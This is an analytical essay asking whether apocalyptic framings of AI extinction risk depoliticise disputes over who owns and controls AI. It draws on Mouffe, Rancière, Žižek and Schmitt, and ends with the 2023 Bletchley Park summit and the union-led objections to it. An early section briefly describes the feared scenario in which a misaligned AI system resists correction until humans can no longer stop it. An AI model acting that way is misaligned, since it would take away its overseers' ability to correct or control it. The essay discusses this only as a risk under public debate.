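# Apocalyptic AI risk framing and the post-political condition

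## The question and the terms it needs

Governments, companies, trade unions and researchers argue publicly about artificial intelligence (AI), including its effects on jobs, copyright, surveillance and weapons, and whether it could one day end humanity. Some critics nevertheless say that AI is ceasing to be a political issue, because talk of a danger to everyone crowds out other questions, such as who owns the systems, who profits from them and who decides what gets built. This claim is puzzling, given how much people openly disagree about AI.

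Political theorists faced the same puzzle earlier with climate change. In *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010), the geographer Erik Swyngedouw wrote that the climate is "seemingly politicized as never before", yet a number of influential philosophers insist that public life has been losing its political character for decades. He argued that the two go together because images of a coming catastrophe set humanity as a whole against a common threat, and people stop arguing about the economic order. No published study appears to apply the whole theory to AI, so anyone who does so has to check each step.

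The geographers Davidson and Iveson (2017) stress in *Presupposing Democracy* that the diagnosis never implied silence. A post-political society may be full of critique and discontent, which resolves part of the puzzle. The critics' case therefore depends on whether any quarrel about AI reaches the arrangements under which companies build and sell the technology, not on how many quarrels there are. But if both dispute and silence fit the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. That is a good reason to break it into smaller claims that could turn out false one at a time.

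### What existential risk from AI means

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) gives his 2013 wording as the field's common definition. That definition covers both the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic destruction of that life's potential for a desirable future. A tyranny that nobody could ever overturn would count under the second part, even if humanity survived.

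People who worry about such a risk from AI usually have two routes in mind, loss of control and misuse. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check what goals it has learned. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. The fear behind loss of control is that a misaligned system with enough skill at planning, persuasion and research could resist correction until people could no longer stop it. In misuse, the system does what its users ask, and they use it to cause harm. A small group might design a pathogen with its help, or a government might use it to take power permanently. Researchers dispute how likely either route is.

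### Depoliticisation, consensus and the post-political condition

Researchers who study these risks and those who study the decline of politics have engaged little with each other's work. Hecker found in 2018 that neither history nor political theory was prominent in existential risk research. He also found no discussion of existential risk research's ideas in political science, apart from two passing references by scholars of international relations. The political theorists' terms therefore need some explaining.

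Depoliticisation is any process that turns a matter of collective choice into one of expertise, necessity or administration. Governments can hand a decision to an unelected body, as many have done with interest rates and central banks. They can bind themselves with a rule and then tell voters they have no choice. They can also persuade the public that a question was never political. None of this is sinister in itself, since a decision that has to hold for thirty years may well turn out better if it is kept out of the electoral cycle. But people who would have chosen differently lose the forum where they could have objected.

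In *Against an ebbing tide* (2011), an interview with Paul Bowman and Richard Stamp, the French philosopher Jacques Rancière gives the example of a state that presents a pension reform as a purely technical matter of revenues, expenditures and projections. But a projection raises the question of who is capable of thinking about the future, which restarts the quarrel over equality. Rancière calls the state's effort to shut down such disputes "a permanent work of depoliticisation". The work is permanent because, on his account, the state's own managerial acts keep reopening the dispute.

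Consensus is a trickier word. The theorists use it to mean a settled view of what the questions are and who is competent to answer them, within which parties may still differ about a good deal. They do not object to people agreeing. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in *For a Leftist Appropriation of the European Legacy*, describes a process in which interest groups negotiate a compromise that then passes for a more or less universal consensus. Scientific consensus is different. Climate scientists agree that emissions warm the planet, but it does not follow that a carbon market is the right remedy, or that the economy that produced the emissions should otherwise stay as it is. Much of the argument about climate politics is about how easily people move from the scientific kind of agreement to the political kind. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction.

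In the post-political condition, people manage their disputes within a framework, above all the market economy, that is not itself open to dispute. In Žižek's version, parties with rival visions of society give way to "a collaboration of enlightened technocrats", such as economists and specialists in public opinion, with liberal multiculturalists, and the state is reduced to serving the needs of the market and of a tolerant humanitarianism. In his book *Violence*, as quoted in First Things' *No Higher Cause*, he defines post-politics more briefly as a politics that claims to leave ideological struggle behind and focus on "expert management and administration".

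Žižek thinks post-politics is worse than the older ways of containing conflict. Building on Rancière's work, he lists four of these. Arch-politics seeks a closed community in which everybody has a natural place. Para-politics admits conflict, but only as a regulated competition for office. Meta-politics, the Marxist variant, treats political conflict as the shadow of an economic process, and ultra-politics turns it into war against an enemy. He argues that all four still have to deal with the conflict they try to contain. In his account, post-politics "forecloses" conflict, a psychoanalytic term for shutting something out so completely that it never registers, and what is shut out comes back in another form, such as racism against immigrants. This is a bold explanation of racism, and he does not test it against rival explanations in the essay.

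### Where the word comes from

The usual history of the term is that Žižek used "post-politics" in 1999 and credited it to Rancière, who later denied ever having used it. The denial circulates second-hand, but both writers' own texts fit it fairly well. Žižek wrote his essay on the European legacy when *La mésentente* (1995) was still Rancière's latest book. The essay summarises Rancière at length, then introduces post-politics as something the older forms do not cover, without presenting it as Rancière's concept. Rancière's own word in *La mésentente* was "post-democracy".

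The interviews also support the denial. In Lie and Rancière (2006), *Our police order*, the interviewer, Truls Lie, brings up post-politics and credits it to Žižek. Rancière himself speaks of a "police order", his name for the arrangement that assigns people their places and decides whose speech counts as argument. Five years later he told Bowman and Stamp that his work had begun with a "resolute opposition to notions of the end", including the end of politics. The interviews don't prove the denial, but given that opposition, it would be surprising to find the term at the centre of his thought.

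Whether the idea is credited to Žižek or Rancière matters because they describe different things. Žižek describes a regime, something close to an epoch. Rancière describes work that the state is always doing and never completes, in which politics and administration are opposed in principle but constantly mixed in practice. If the thesis about AI is that society has already entered a post-political age, testing it would mean characterising the whole society, and it would be easy to find evidence for whatever one expected. The thesis that certain ways of talking about AI depoliticise it can be tested against particular statements, laws and campaigns. This second thesis, which follows Rancière's account of a process, claims less and is much easier to disprove if it is wrong.

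### Three claims in one thesis

Apocalyptic framing is the practice of presenting a danger as the possible end of humanity or civilisation, with little time left to act. The thesis that apocalyptic framing depoliticises AI is really a bundle of three claims:

1. People present the danger from AI as a threat to humanity as a whole.
2. This way of presenting it produces a consensus.
3. The consensus hides the dispute over who owns AI, who builds it and who decides about it.

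The easiest of these claims to check is that people present AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, since we can read what they wrote. It is harder to say what they mean by "humanity". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the field of existential risk often speaks for humanity as a whole while relying on the values of a narrow group. They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Most people would probably not class that future with nuclear war. On this view, using the word "humanity" this way already involves a contestable idea of what humanity is for.

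But an appeal to the whole can also be a declaration of conflict. Žižek, following Rancière, sees such appeals as central to politics. In the French Revolution the third estate, the commoners, declared itself identical with the nation, against the aristocracy and the clergy. A part of society without proper standing was claiming to speak for everyone. In the same essay, though, Žižek is suspicious of "humanity" as the reference point of human rights, because it can be used to justify police interventions against sovereign states. So the word alone settles little, and one has to ask who is using it and whether they are using it against anybody.

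The claim that this framing produces a consensus is causal, and it can fail in two ways. The warnings may produce a dispute instead, for instance if other experts call them fantasy. Or there may be a consensus with a different cause. In Žižek's account, technocrats, negotiation and the demands of the market are enough to bring about post-politics without any apocalypse. If ministers of every party agree that their country must not fall behind in AI, they may agree entirely because of trade and defence, not because of talk of extinction.

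There is at least a reason to ask whether apocalyptic framing hides the dispute over ownership and control. Hecker lists Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of existential risk research, financial or otherwise, and Cremer and Kemp add that the field's rich donors often hold advisory positions. Some of the people who have helped to publicise the danger have thus also had a stake in the technology industry. Their involvement doesn't show that the framing hides the dispute, because that would require some evidence that people would argue more about ownership if they heard less about extinction.

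An invented example shows how the three claims can be true or false independently. Suppose a group of scientists publishes one sentence: "Advanced AI threatens humanity, and the world must make preventing this a priority." Suppose a trade union then publishes another: "The largest AI companies must open their laboratories to a public inspector, and must train no bigger model until the inspector agrees." The scientists' warning refers only to humanity and doesn't mention ownership, but that omission alone doesn't keep ownership out of the debate. The union's demand names companies, and the union could give the warning as its reason: because these systems might kill everyone, no private board should decide about them alone. A danger to all of humanity would then have opened the dispute over control instead of closing it. If every government instead endorsed the warning and invited the same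 companies to write the rules, and nobody in office asked why, that would support the critics' case.

### A thesis about framing

The three claims concern how people present the danger of AI and what follows from presenting it that way, not how great the danger is. People can accept or reject them whatever they think the chance of extinction from AI is, and even someone who puts it at one in three can accept all of them. Likewise, the argument about apocalyptic images of climate change holds even if the physical science is exactly as climatologists report it. Cremer and Kemp take a similar position on existential risk. They call the growing academic attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue", but object to the terms in which the leading approach discusses it.

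Critics sometimes make a stronger charge, that somebody has invented or exaggerated the threat. Rancière's remarks on fear in the 2006 interview are about such a case, the weapons of mass destruction that the Bush administration attributed to Iraq. He was struck by how easy it was "to impose the existence of something which does not exist at all", and by how a government can manage a frightened population by naming what threatens it. That example shouldn't be applied to AI without argument. The thesis about framing can hold even if the danger is real and everyone is sincere, because a scientist can sign a warning in good faith and still help to narrow the debate.

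The size of the danger does affect how much the narrowing of debate matters. Someone who believes that only a few years remain to prevent extinction may agree that the warnings push questions of ownership aside and still think this is justified. To persuade this person, critics must also show either that setting those questions aside does more harm than it seems to, or that the dispute over who controls AI is part of preventing the catastrophe.

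## Mouffe on conflict, consensus and the appeal to humanity

The claim that talk of extinction hides a dispute assumes that a dispute exists. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that one always does. She developed this argument while social democrats such as Tony Blair were moving to the centre and calling the contest between left and right out of date. In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) argues against liberal philosophers who hope for a rational agreement about justice. In *On the Political*, Mouffe (2005) directs the argument at sociologists and politicians who believed that partisan conflict was ending. Neither book discusses AI, so applying her argument to it is an extension that she might reject.

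Mouffe distinguishes "politics" from "the political". Politics is the set of practices and institutions through which people organise their life together. The political is the dimension of antagonism, which she believes every human society contains. By antagonism she means conflict between a "we" and a "they" who see each other as enemies and share no common ground.

### From "we" and "they" to exclusion

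Mouffe starts from the claim that a group can define itself only by distinguishing itself from others. She calls what lies outside the group the "constitutive outside", a term she takes from the American philosopher Henry Staten. The distinction need not be hostile. Catholics are a distinct group only because some people are not Catholic, yet the two can live on the same street for centuries. The relation becomes antagonistic when one side starts to see the other as a threat to its identity or existence, as in Mouffe's example of the break-up of Yugoslavia. Since any difference between groups could become antagonistic, she concludes that no society can permanently rule out antagonism.

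For Mouffe, hegemony is a social order that is held in place by power and has come to look natural, though it could have been otherwise. Later generations forgot the decisions that established it, and the results became common sense. Her main example is the free-market economy of the 1990s, which, she complains, social democrats had come to treat as an unavoidable fate called globalisation.

For Mouffe, hegemony implies exclusion, because if an order could have been different, whoever established it shut out some alternative and the people who wanted it. Every consensus therefore excludes someone, and in *Agonistics* (2013) she concludes that people should give up the search for a consensus without exclusion.

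Mouffe tests her argument on the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted citizens with different religions and moral outlooks to agree on principles of justice, but limited the agreement to "reasonable" people. Mouffe points out that these are the people who already accept the fundamentals of liberalism. She agrees with Rawls that the others must be excluded, because one state cannot run on contradictory principles of legitimacy, but she objects that he presents a political decision as a requirement of morality and reason. This makes anyone who later challenges the arrangement look irrational, and it leaves the losing side with no recognised way to reopen the question.

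Suppose a government invites "responsible" experts to advise it on AI, and counts people as responsible only if they accept that private companies will build the most advanced systems. This excludes anyone who wants public ownership, or wants nobody to build such systems, before the first meeting. On Mouffe's view, the government may be entitled to exclude them, but it should admit that it has chosen to do so, so that others can contest the choice.

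### How denied conflict returns

Mouffe expects that when the main parties stop offering alternatives to a political order, people who are unhappy with it will look for other collective identities, often national, ethnic or religious. She also expects the parties in the consensus to describe these new opponents as evil, because those parties have given up the vocabulary for describing them as political rivals. Politics is then, in her phrase, "played out in the moral register", and opponents become an evil to eradicate rather than rivals to defeat.

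Mouffe's most detailed example is Austria. After the Second World War, the conservative People's Party and the Socialist Party governed together and divided the top posts in banks, hospitals, schools and nationalised industries between them. Jörg Haider took over the small Freedom Party in 1986, set the people against the governing elites, and made it the country's second-largest party by the 1999 election. When the conservatives formed a government with it in 2000, the other fourteen governments of the European Union imposed diplomatic sanctions before the coalition had done anything. Mouffe thinks the condemnation let politicians elsewhere feel virtuous and avoid asking why voters had left the two governing parties.

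Mouffe's explanation is plausible, but her evidence is weaker than her conclusion. She starts from countries where right-wing populists had done well and finds that the established parties in each had grown alike. To show that this similarity matters, she would also need to look at countries where the parties had grown alike but no populists had broken through. She does mention Britain as an apparent counter-example, and suggests, based on the 2004 European elections, that it might soon stop being one. That was a good guess in hindsight, but it doesn't separate the effect of consensus from the effects of immigration, unemployment or a talented leader.

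### Adversaries and conflictual consensus

Mouffe proposes agonism, which is conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their position. They believe no rational argument will settle the matter, but they still treat each other as members of the same political community. Mouffe calls them "friendly enemies". Her model is the writer Elias Canetti's description of parliament, in which a vote measures the strength of two camps, as a battle would, after both have given up killing. The losing party doesn't come to believe it was wrong, but it admits defeat and waits for the next vote.

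For Mouffe, adversaries wage an agonistic struggle over the underlying relations of power. She regards two parties that take turns in office without disturbing those relations as only rival elites. By this standard, two companies racing to sell the best AI model are not adversaries, and neither are two parties that differ slightly about how to license such models.

Mouffe says that agonism also needs consensus, provided that dissent accompanies it. In what she calls a "conflictual consensus", the parties agree on the values of liberty and equality for all but disagree about what these mean and how to put them into practice. She would exclude people who reject the values altogether, but she regards drawing that line as a political decision, which must stay open to challenge. So she opposes a consensus whose supporters deny that it excludes anyone. If nearly everyone agreed that companies must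 test their AI systems for dangerous abilities, that agreement alone would give her no reason to object, as long as people could still fight over who does the testing and what happens when a system fails.

Mouffe's criticism of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck comes closest to the argument about AI. Beck held that industrial countries had become a "risk society", in which the main conflicts are about how to prevent and control the dangers of modern production rather than about income, jobs and welfare. He thought that left and right no longer described such conflicts, and that pairs such as safe and unsafe described them better. Mouffe replies that Beck, like the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, says little about power or about the new class that has gained from these changes. She adds that the only radical opponent in their scheme is the traditionalist or fundamentalist who resists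 progress, and that the scheme treats him as someone nobody needs to bargain with.

Much of the public argument about AI runs along Beck's axis. People ask whether a system is safe, and they may answer competently without ever mentioning who owns it. Mouffe is a little hard on Beck, though, because he also wanted forums in which citizens, experts, politicians and industrialists would decide such matters together. People who care about safety can also want the public to decide what counts as safe.

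### Schmitt on humanity

Mouffe took her account of the political from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. She knows that many readers find this choice offensive, and replies that readers should judge theorists by the force of their arguments. Schmitt wrote in *The Concept of the Political* that the distinction between friend and enemy defines the political. Humanity as a whole therefore cannot be a political group, because it "has no enemy, at least not on this planet" (quoted in Kumankov 2015).

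Schmitt also argued that a state fighting in humanity's name is still one state fighting another, and that it claims for itself a word that belongs to everyone and denies it to its opponent. Adapting a line from the French anarchist Proudhon, he remarked that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He thought such claims made wars crueller, because if one side represents humanity, the other is an outlaw from it, and no means of fighting an outlaw seems excessive.

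Mouffe keeps much of Schmitt's argument. She agrees that a consensus rests on acts of exclusion, and she uses his suspicion of appeals to "humanity" against the American "war on terror" and against plans for a single world order built on Western institutions. She also quotes his advice to ask who gets to interpret words such as "peace", "disarmament" and "security". One could ask the same about "AI safety". A government, a company and a trade union may all want safe AI, but whichever of them defines the term will have settled much of what the others wanted to argue about.

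Mouffe rejects Schmitt's belief that a democratic people must be homogeneous and that the only legitimate pluralism is between states. She wants pluralism inside the state, so she denies that a conflict must be between friend and enemy to be political. This makes room for the adversary. She calls this method thinking "with Schmitt against Schmitt".

### Who "they" could be

A hostile AI is a hard case for these arguments. Schmitt could say that humanity has no enemy because he was thinking of human enemies. If people built a machine that tried to destroy them, humanity would have an enemy on this planet. Warnings about extinction from AI could then count as political to the highest degree, since they describe a "they" who threatens the existence of the "we". But that depends on who "they" are, which a sentence like "Humanity must prevent an AI catastrophe" does not specify.

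*The AI.* If the enemy is a misaligned system that resists human control, the relation looks antagonistic by Mouffe's definition, since the system threatens everyone and shares no common ground with them. But Schmitt's test, which Mouffe quotes, is whether an opposition is strong enough "to group human beings effectively according to friend and enemy". An opposition between humanity and a machine puts all human beings in the same group until some of them take the machine's side or deny that it is dangerous. The machine can't be an adversary either, because no one expects it to accept defeat in a vote. Only a problem of defence remains, which people will tend to leave to specialists. The companies that built the system can then join the "we", and some of those specialists will work for them. Filled in this way, the sentence does depoliticise, and picturing the AI vividly as an agent makes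 it easier to forget its makers.

The art historian T. J. Demos (2026) makes a related charge in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*. He counts AI superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the "hallucinated villains" that the technological right uses to mobilise a following while a few billionaires grow richer. He contrasts this with the left populism of Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, the Argentine theorist with whom she wrote her first major book. Left populism joins many unsatisfied demands into one movement against a common elite, in this case the class that owns the platforms. Demos writes mainly about video art and borrows only this part of the theory. He asserts without argument that the villain is imaginary, but his contrast doesn't depend on that.

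*The developers.* Suppose campaigners accuse the companies of gambling with everyone's lives and, like the imaginary trade union that wanted a public inspector, demand a power to stop them. This divides human beings from one another. The developers can answer back, lobby parliament, and lose. Whether they become adversaries or enemies depends on how campaigners treat them. Campaigners who call them criminals against humanity put them outside the human community, which is what Schmitt warned about. If campaigners instead argue that no private board should hold such power, and accept the companies' right to argue the opposite, the conflict is agonistic. In a weaker version, campaigners only want a careful company to replace a reckless one. That would replace one member of an elite with another, and Mouffe would hardly count it as a challenge to the existing order.

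*Those who want to go faster.* Here the line runs between people who fear catastrophe and people who expect abundance, a quarrel Demos calls the "boomer-doomer dialectic". He discusses a 2023 video, *Literally No Place*, in which the artists Daniel Felstead and Jenn Leung stage the quarrel and dismiss both camps as the same men pursuing power and money. Demos, unlike them, thinks the debate matters. It offers people a choice between different futures, as Mouffe asks of democratic politics. But it follows Beck's division between safe and unsafe, and slowing a company down does not change who owns it.

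Whether the dispute over speed goes deeper depends on the remedy. If the companies slow down voluntarily, they still make the decisions. If a public authority gains the power to halt a training run, that limits what owners may do with their property. Mouffe lists the inviolable rights of property among the dogmas that had become common sense, so a fight over that power would be a fight over hegemony, even if the people who started it cared only about survival.

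Some people argue that humanity must prevent an AI catastrophe, and that their country must therefore build the most powerful systems before a hostile one does. This is nearly Schmitt's own example, in which one state takes up the cause of humanity and denies it to another. Relations between the two states are not post-political, since their enmity is open. Domestic politics can still become post-political, because anyone who questions the national AI companies seems to be helping the enemy, and parties that disagree on everything else form a consensus.

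For relations between states, Mouffe recommends a world of several regional powers that accept one another's legitimacy and share some institutions. She expects conflicts in such a world to be less likely to turn into enmity than under a single dominant power. She offers little support for this, and Europe before 1914 had several great powers that still went to war. Applied to AI, her proposal would suggest a treaty between states that remain rivals but do not each claim to be saving mankind from the other.

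The AI version supports the thesis best and the version aimed at developers supports it least, while the versions about speed and about a rival state partly support it. Speakers also move between these versions, sometimes within a single speech, so a critic has to look at what they ask for as well as whom they blame.

### Does the argument need antagonism?

Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, describes Mouffe's central complaint about liberals such as Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas: they refuse to acknowledge conflict at the level of ontology, that is, as part of what a society is. An obvious reply is that she assumes this without showing it. Even if every group needs an outside, it doesn't follow that the outside must consist of other living people. A country can define itself against its own past, as Germany has done since 1945, and humanity might define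 itself against the wars it used to fight. Any difference could become hostile, but it doesn't follow that hostility is always at work somewhere. Mouffe sometimes claims only that antagonism is always possible. At other times she writes as if it were always present, and her case against consensus gets much of its force from this stronger claim.

Mouffe also cites Freud on the human inclination to aggression and Canetti on the wish to lose oneself in a crowd, though this won't persuade readers who doubt Freud. In any case, she says in her introduction that she won't try to convince liberals that hers is the "true" understanding of the political, but will show what happens when people deny it. This is a fair way to argue, but it makes her case depend more on examples like Austria, which can't fully support it.

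The thesis about AI doesn't require the strong premise that conflict belongs to the nature of society. Critics need to show only that people have conflicting interests in AI now, as do a company that wants to automate a job and the worker who holds it. They also need Mouffe's more modest point that an arrangement can look natural after people have forgotten that somebody chose it, which can be checked case by case.

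Another objection is that Mouffe distrusts appeals to shared values, yet requires adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality and to recognise one another as legitimate. Her position therefore begins to resemble the one she attacks. She concedes the likeness to Rawls, but says that he grounds the limits on disagreement in reason and morality, while she regards them as political and therefore revisable. A smaller part of her reply, which follows Wittgenstein, is that people hold democratic values because they have grown up in a democratic way of life. Her reply answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but it leaves her with less to say to somebody who asks why adversaries should respect one another, because she can only answer that this is how people like us do things.

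If conflictual consensus is legitimate, perhaps "humanity must survive" can serve as the shared ground, with people free to fight over what survival requires. Nearly everyone accepts it, and it seems to ask less of people than equality does. But it is a poor substitute for liberty and equality in one respect, because those values give the losers something to appeal to. A translator whose employer replaces her with software can complain in the name of equality that she had no say, and her employer, who professes the same value, has to answer her. She can't make that complaint in the name of human survival. If survival becomes the only value that everyone must honour, her grievance no longer counts as an argument. Survival could work as common ground alongside liberty and equality, but it would cause trouble if people used it to override them.

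### Fear with an adversary

Mouffe's later work makes it harder to argue that fear in itself depoliticises. In *Towards a Green Democratic Revolution: Left Populism and the Power of Affects* (2022), she wants the left to enlist people's fear for the planet and their wish for protection in a partisan project. This shifts her emphasis more than her position, since she had already argued in 2005 that politics must have a hold on people's desires and fantasies, and that democrats who appeal only to reason leave the passions to demagogues.

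Climate activists had tried something similar. Hammond's (2021) *Post-Political Communication and Sustainability* describes Climate Justice Action, a network that campaigned around the 2009 United Nations summit in Copenhagen. Its members wanted to break the consensus there, and one of their slogans was "climate change is a symptom, capitalism the crisis". They still wanted to stop global warming, but they blamed an economic system for it. They also tried to avoid the language of a ticking clock, though they did not always succeed. Hammond compares the network with Extinction Rebellion, which relied heavily on the language of emergency and had reportedly received £50,000 from hedge funds by April 2019. Extinction Rebellion appealed to fear at least as strongly, but some of the people whom an anti-capitalist movement would have opposed were willing to fund it.

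If Mouffe's later view is right, whether fear of extinction by AI depoliticises depends on who the opponent is. It depoliticises when the only opponent is a machine, or when there is none, but it can open a dispute over control when people direct it at those who decide what gets built. An AI left populist could accept this and drop Demos's claim that superintelligence is a hallucination. By calling the danger imaginary, Demos gives up a passion that Mouffe would tell him to draw on, and leaves it for the companies and governments that offer protection on their own terms to use.

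A partisan movement also has drawbacks. Some people who fear AI are content with private ownership, and a campaign against the owners would drive them away even if they might have backed the same safety rule. Climate campaigners could also name the fossil fuel industry as an adversary and point to its long record of visible damage, whereas campaigners against AI developers would be asking people to oppose companies over a disaster that has not happened. Many of those people like the companies' products.

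## Rancière on who counts as a party to a dispute

The adversaries in Mouffe's theory accept that they are arguing with each other, whereas Rancière starts with people whom the other side does not regard as taking part in an argument. He developed the idea in *La mésentente* (1995), translated as *Disagreement* (1999), and condensed it in "Ten Theses on Politics" (2001). He doesn't discuss AI in either text, so applying his terms to an AI summit extends his theory, as it did Mouffe's.

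### The police order and the miscount

Rancière uses "police" to mean the whole order that assigns people their places, including ministries, workplaces, schools and everyday habits as well as uniformed officers. Dillon explains in *The Polemical Politics of Jacques Rancière* that this order includes most of what political scientists study, such as the command of armies and the management of interests. Rancière doesn't use the word as an insult, because he thinks one police order can be better than another. For him, the best is the one that people claiming equality have most often forced out of its routines.

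The police order depends on what Rancière calls the partition of the sensible, where "sensible" means what the senses can take in. This division determines what people see and hear in common, and who belongs where at what time. In *Jacques Rancière*, an interview in the journal Radical Philosophy, he mentions Plato's workers, who have no time to do anything but work. A shoemaker who is always at his bench cannot attend the assembly, so nobody needs to forbid him to speak there.

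Aristotle distinguished animals, whose voices express only pleasure and pain, from human beings, who can argue about what is just. Rancière objects that somebody has to decide which sounds are speech. Suppose a warehouse worker says the software that sets her shifts is unfair. Her manager may hear her words as a sign of stress and refer her to the welfare office, or he may hear the same words as an argument about how to run the warehouse, which he would have to answer.

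For Rancière, every police order counts the parts of the community and gives each its share. He thinks the count is always false, because no natural rule determines what each group deserves and because it leaves some people with no share in deciding common matters. He calls this miscount "the wrong" and those people "the part of those who have no part". His model is the poor of Athens, who had neither wealth nor noble birth and claimed to be the people on the basis of the freedom they shared with every other citizen. Politics, in his sense, occurs when people the order has not counted act as equals and so dispute the count itself.

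Rancière argues that master and servant are already equals. To obey an order, a servant must understand it, and must also understand that he has to obey. The master therefore relies on the same capacity for speech that he denies the servant when he refuses to argue with him. This doesn't show that they have equal expertise, since two people can share a language without being equally good judges of reactor safety. Rancière can accept that, because he treats equality as an assumption that people test by acting on it, and makes no claim about their talents. But his argument leaves open which decisions need special knowledge, and much of the quarrel over AI is about that question.

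### The plebeians on the Aventine

Rancière's best-known case comes from Roman legend. In 494 BC the plebeians, the common people of Rome, left the city together, and the Senate had to send envoys to them. The historian Livy told the story more than four centuries later, and the French writer Pierre-Simon Ballanche retold it in 1829. Santos and Marques, who translated Ballanche's version into Portuguese, call it the account of the first general strike in history and say Rancière was the first to explore its significance.

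In *Disagreement*, Rancière reads Ballanche's version of the plebeian secession as a quarrel over whether there is anything to discuss. The hard-line patricians hold that the plebeians have no names and only make noise, so nobody can have promised them anything. The envoy Menenius Agrippa nevertheless tells them a fable in which the limbs of a body rebel against the belly and starve. He wants to keep them in their place, but by telling them a fable he assumes that they can understand it and that they have to be persuaded. Meanwhile the plebeians act as patricians do, choosing representatives and consulting oracles without asking permission. In the end the senators conclude that they will have to talk to the plebeians.

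Livy's plebeians had a grievance about debt, and a mediator could have found a compromise on interest rates. Rancière is concerned with a different dispute, over whether plebeians and patricians shared a stage on which they could discuss debt at all. In a passage that Dillon quotes, he writes that this kind of conflict "concerns the speech situation itself and its performers". The story can illustrate this idea but hardly confirm it, because it is a nineteenth-century retelling of a legend.

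In his introduction to Rancière's *Dissensus* (2010), the translator Steven Corcoran gives more recent examples. Nineteenth-century workers and women acted on rights that the constitution guaranteed them but that they did not have in practice. East German crowds shouted "We are the people" at a state that already claimed to embody the people.

### Consensus as the annulment of dissensus

Rancière uses "dissensus" for a dispute in which people disagree over who is a party to the discussion and what it is about, as well as over the answer. In "Ten Theses on Politics" he calls consensus the annulment of dissensus. Under consensus, people still quarrel, but only as groups and over interests that the existing order already recognises.

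Corcoran says this happens in two steps. The state first turns the people into a population, which statisticians can divide into categories. Politicians and their experts then take over the few choices that the facts supposedly leave open. Suppose a ministry surveys ten thousand workers about AI and asks a panel of economists to interpret the results. The report may include every worker's opinion, and the ministry may even act on it, but the workers have only supplied data for the economists' argument.

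Rancière differs here from Mouffe, who asks how enemies can become adversaries. In his account, the parties to a political dispute do not exist as parties until some people declare a wrong, so there may not yet be an enemy to turn into an adversary. Corcoran insists that dissensus has nothing to do with Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy, which was Mouffe's starting point. For Rancière, politics disturbs the order that sorts people into such camps.

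In *Konsens, Dissens, Gewalt*, Rancière hypothesizes that when consensus abolishes dissensus, it also releases "naked" forms of intolerance and hatred. This resembles Mouffe's account of Austria, and the same doubt about the evidence applies.

If someone claims that AI threatens everyone, a follower of Mouffe will look for the human opponent the claim leaves out, while a follower of Rancière will ask who took part in deciding that this was the danger and whose objections the others had to answer.

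### Who was at Bletchley Park

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its subject was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, had planned for about 100 people, citing the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

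The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as guests 27 governments besides the host, seven international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 bodies under "Academia and civil society". Half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). More than a third of the 46 were universities or parts of universities. The rest included groups that work on catastrophic risk, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and a few critics of the technology industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list included no trade unions.

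Ministers could say that they had consulted others before the summit. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted a roundtable with civil society groups, and the prime minister's two representatives began talks with other countries and leading AI companies. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government said it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of comments from the defence think tank RUSI, Stephanie Hare argued that preparatory events could not replace the presence of unions and civil liberties groups. She added that a US Senate forum on AI had included such groups. So the British organisers could have invited them too, and the size of the venue does not explain why 40 places on the list went to industry and none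 to a union.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It does not contain the words "humanity" or "extinction". The signatories say that companies should develop AI safely "for the good of all", and warn that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or developers fail to keep them under control. They also note that AI already affects housing, employment and justice, and list human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues that need attention.

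The signatories then set an agenda for "frontier AI risk", which is to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop national policies based on it, including tests and more openness from developers. They do not mention who owns the companies or how few of them there are. In its press release, the UK government (2023) announced a "world-first agreement" and a consensus on further cooperation.

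### The objections

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, had coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories said the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it "a closed door event", too concerned with the remote existential risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harm included people being fired by an algorithm or getting a worse loan because of their postcode. They asked for "an equal seat at the table".

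Amnesty International signed the letter and also published its own objection, *UK Artificial Intelligence Summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023). In it, Damini Satija, who led Amnesty's work on algorithms, warned against letting "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" lead the summit at the expense of people whom AI already harms. She thought the agenda clearly favoured the technology industry.

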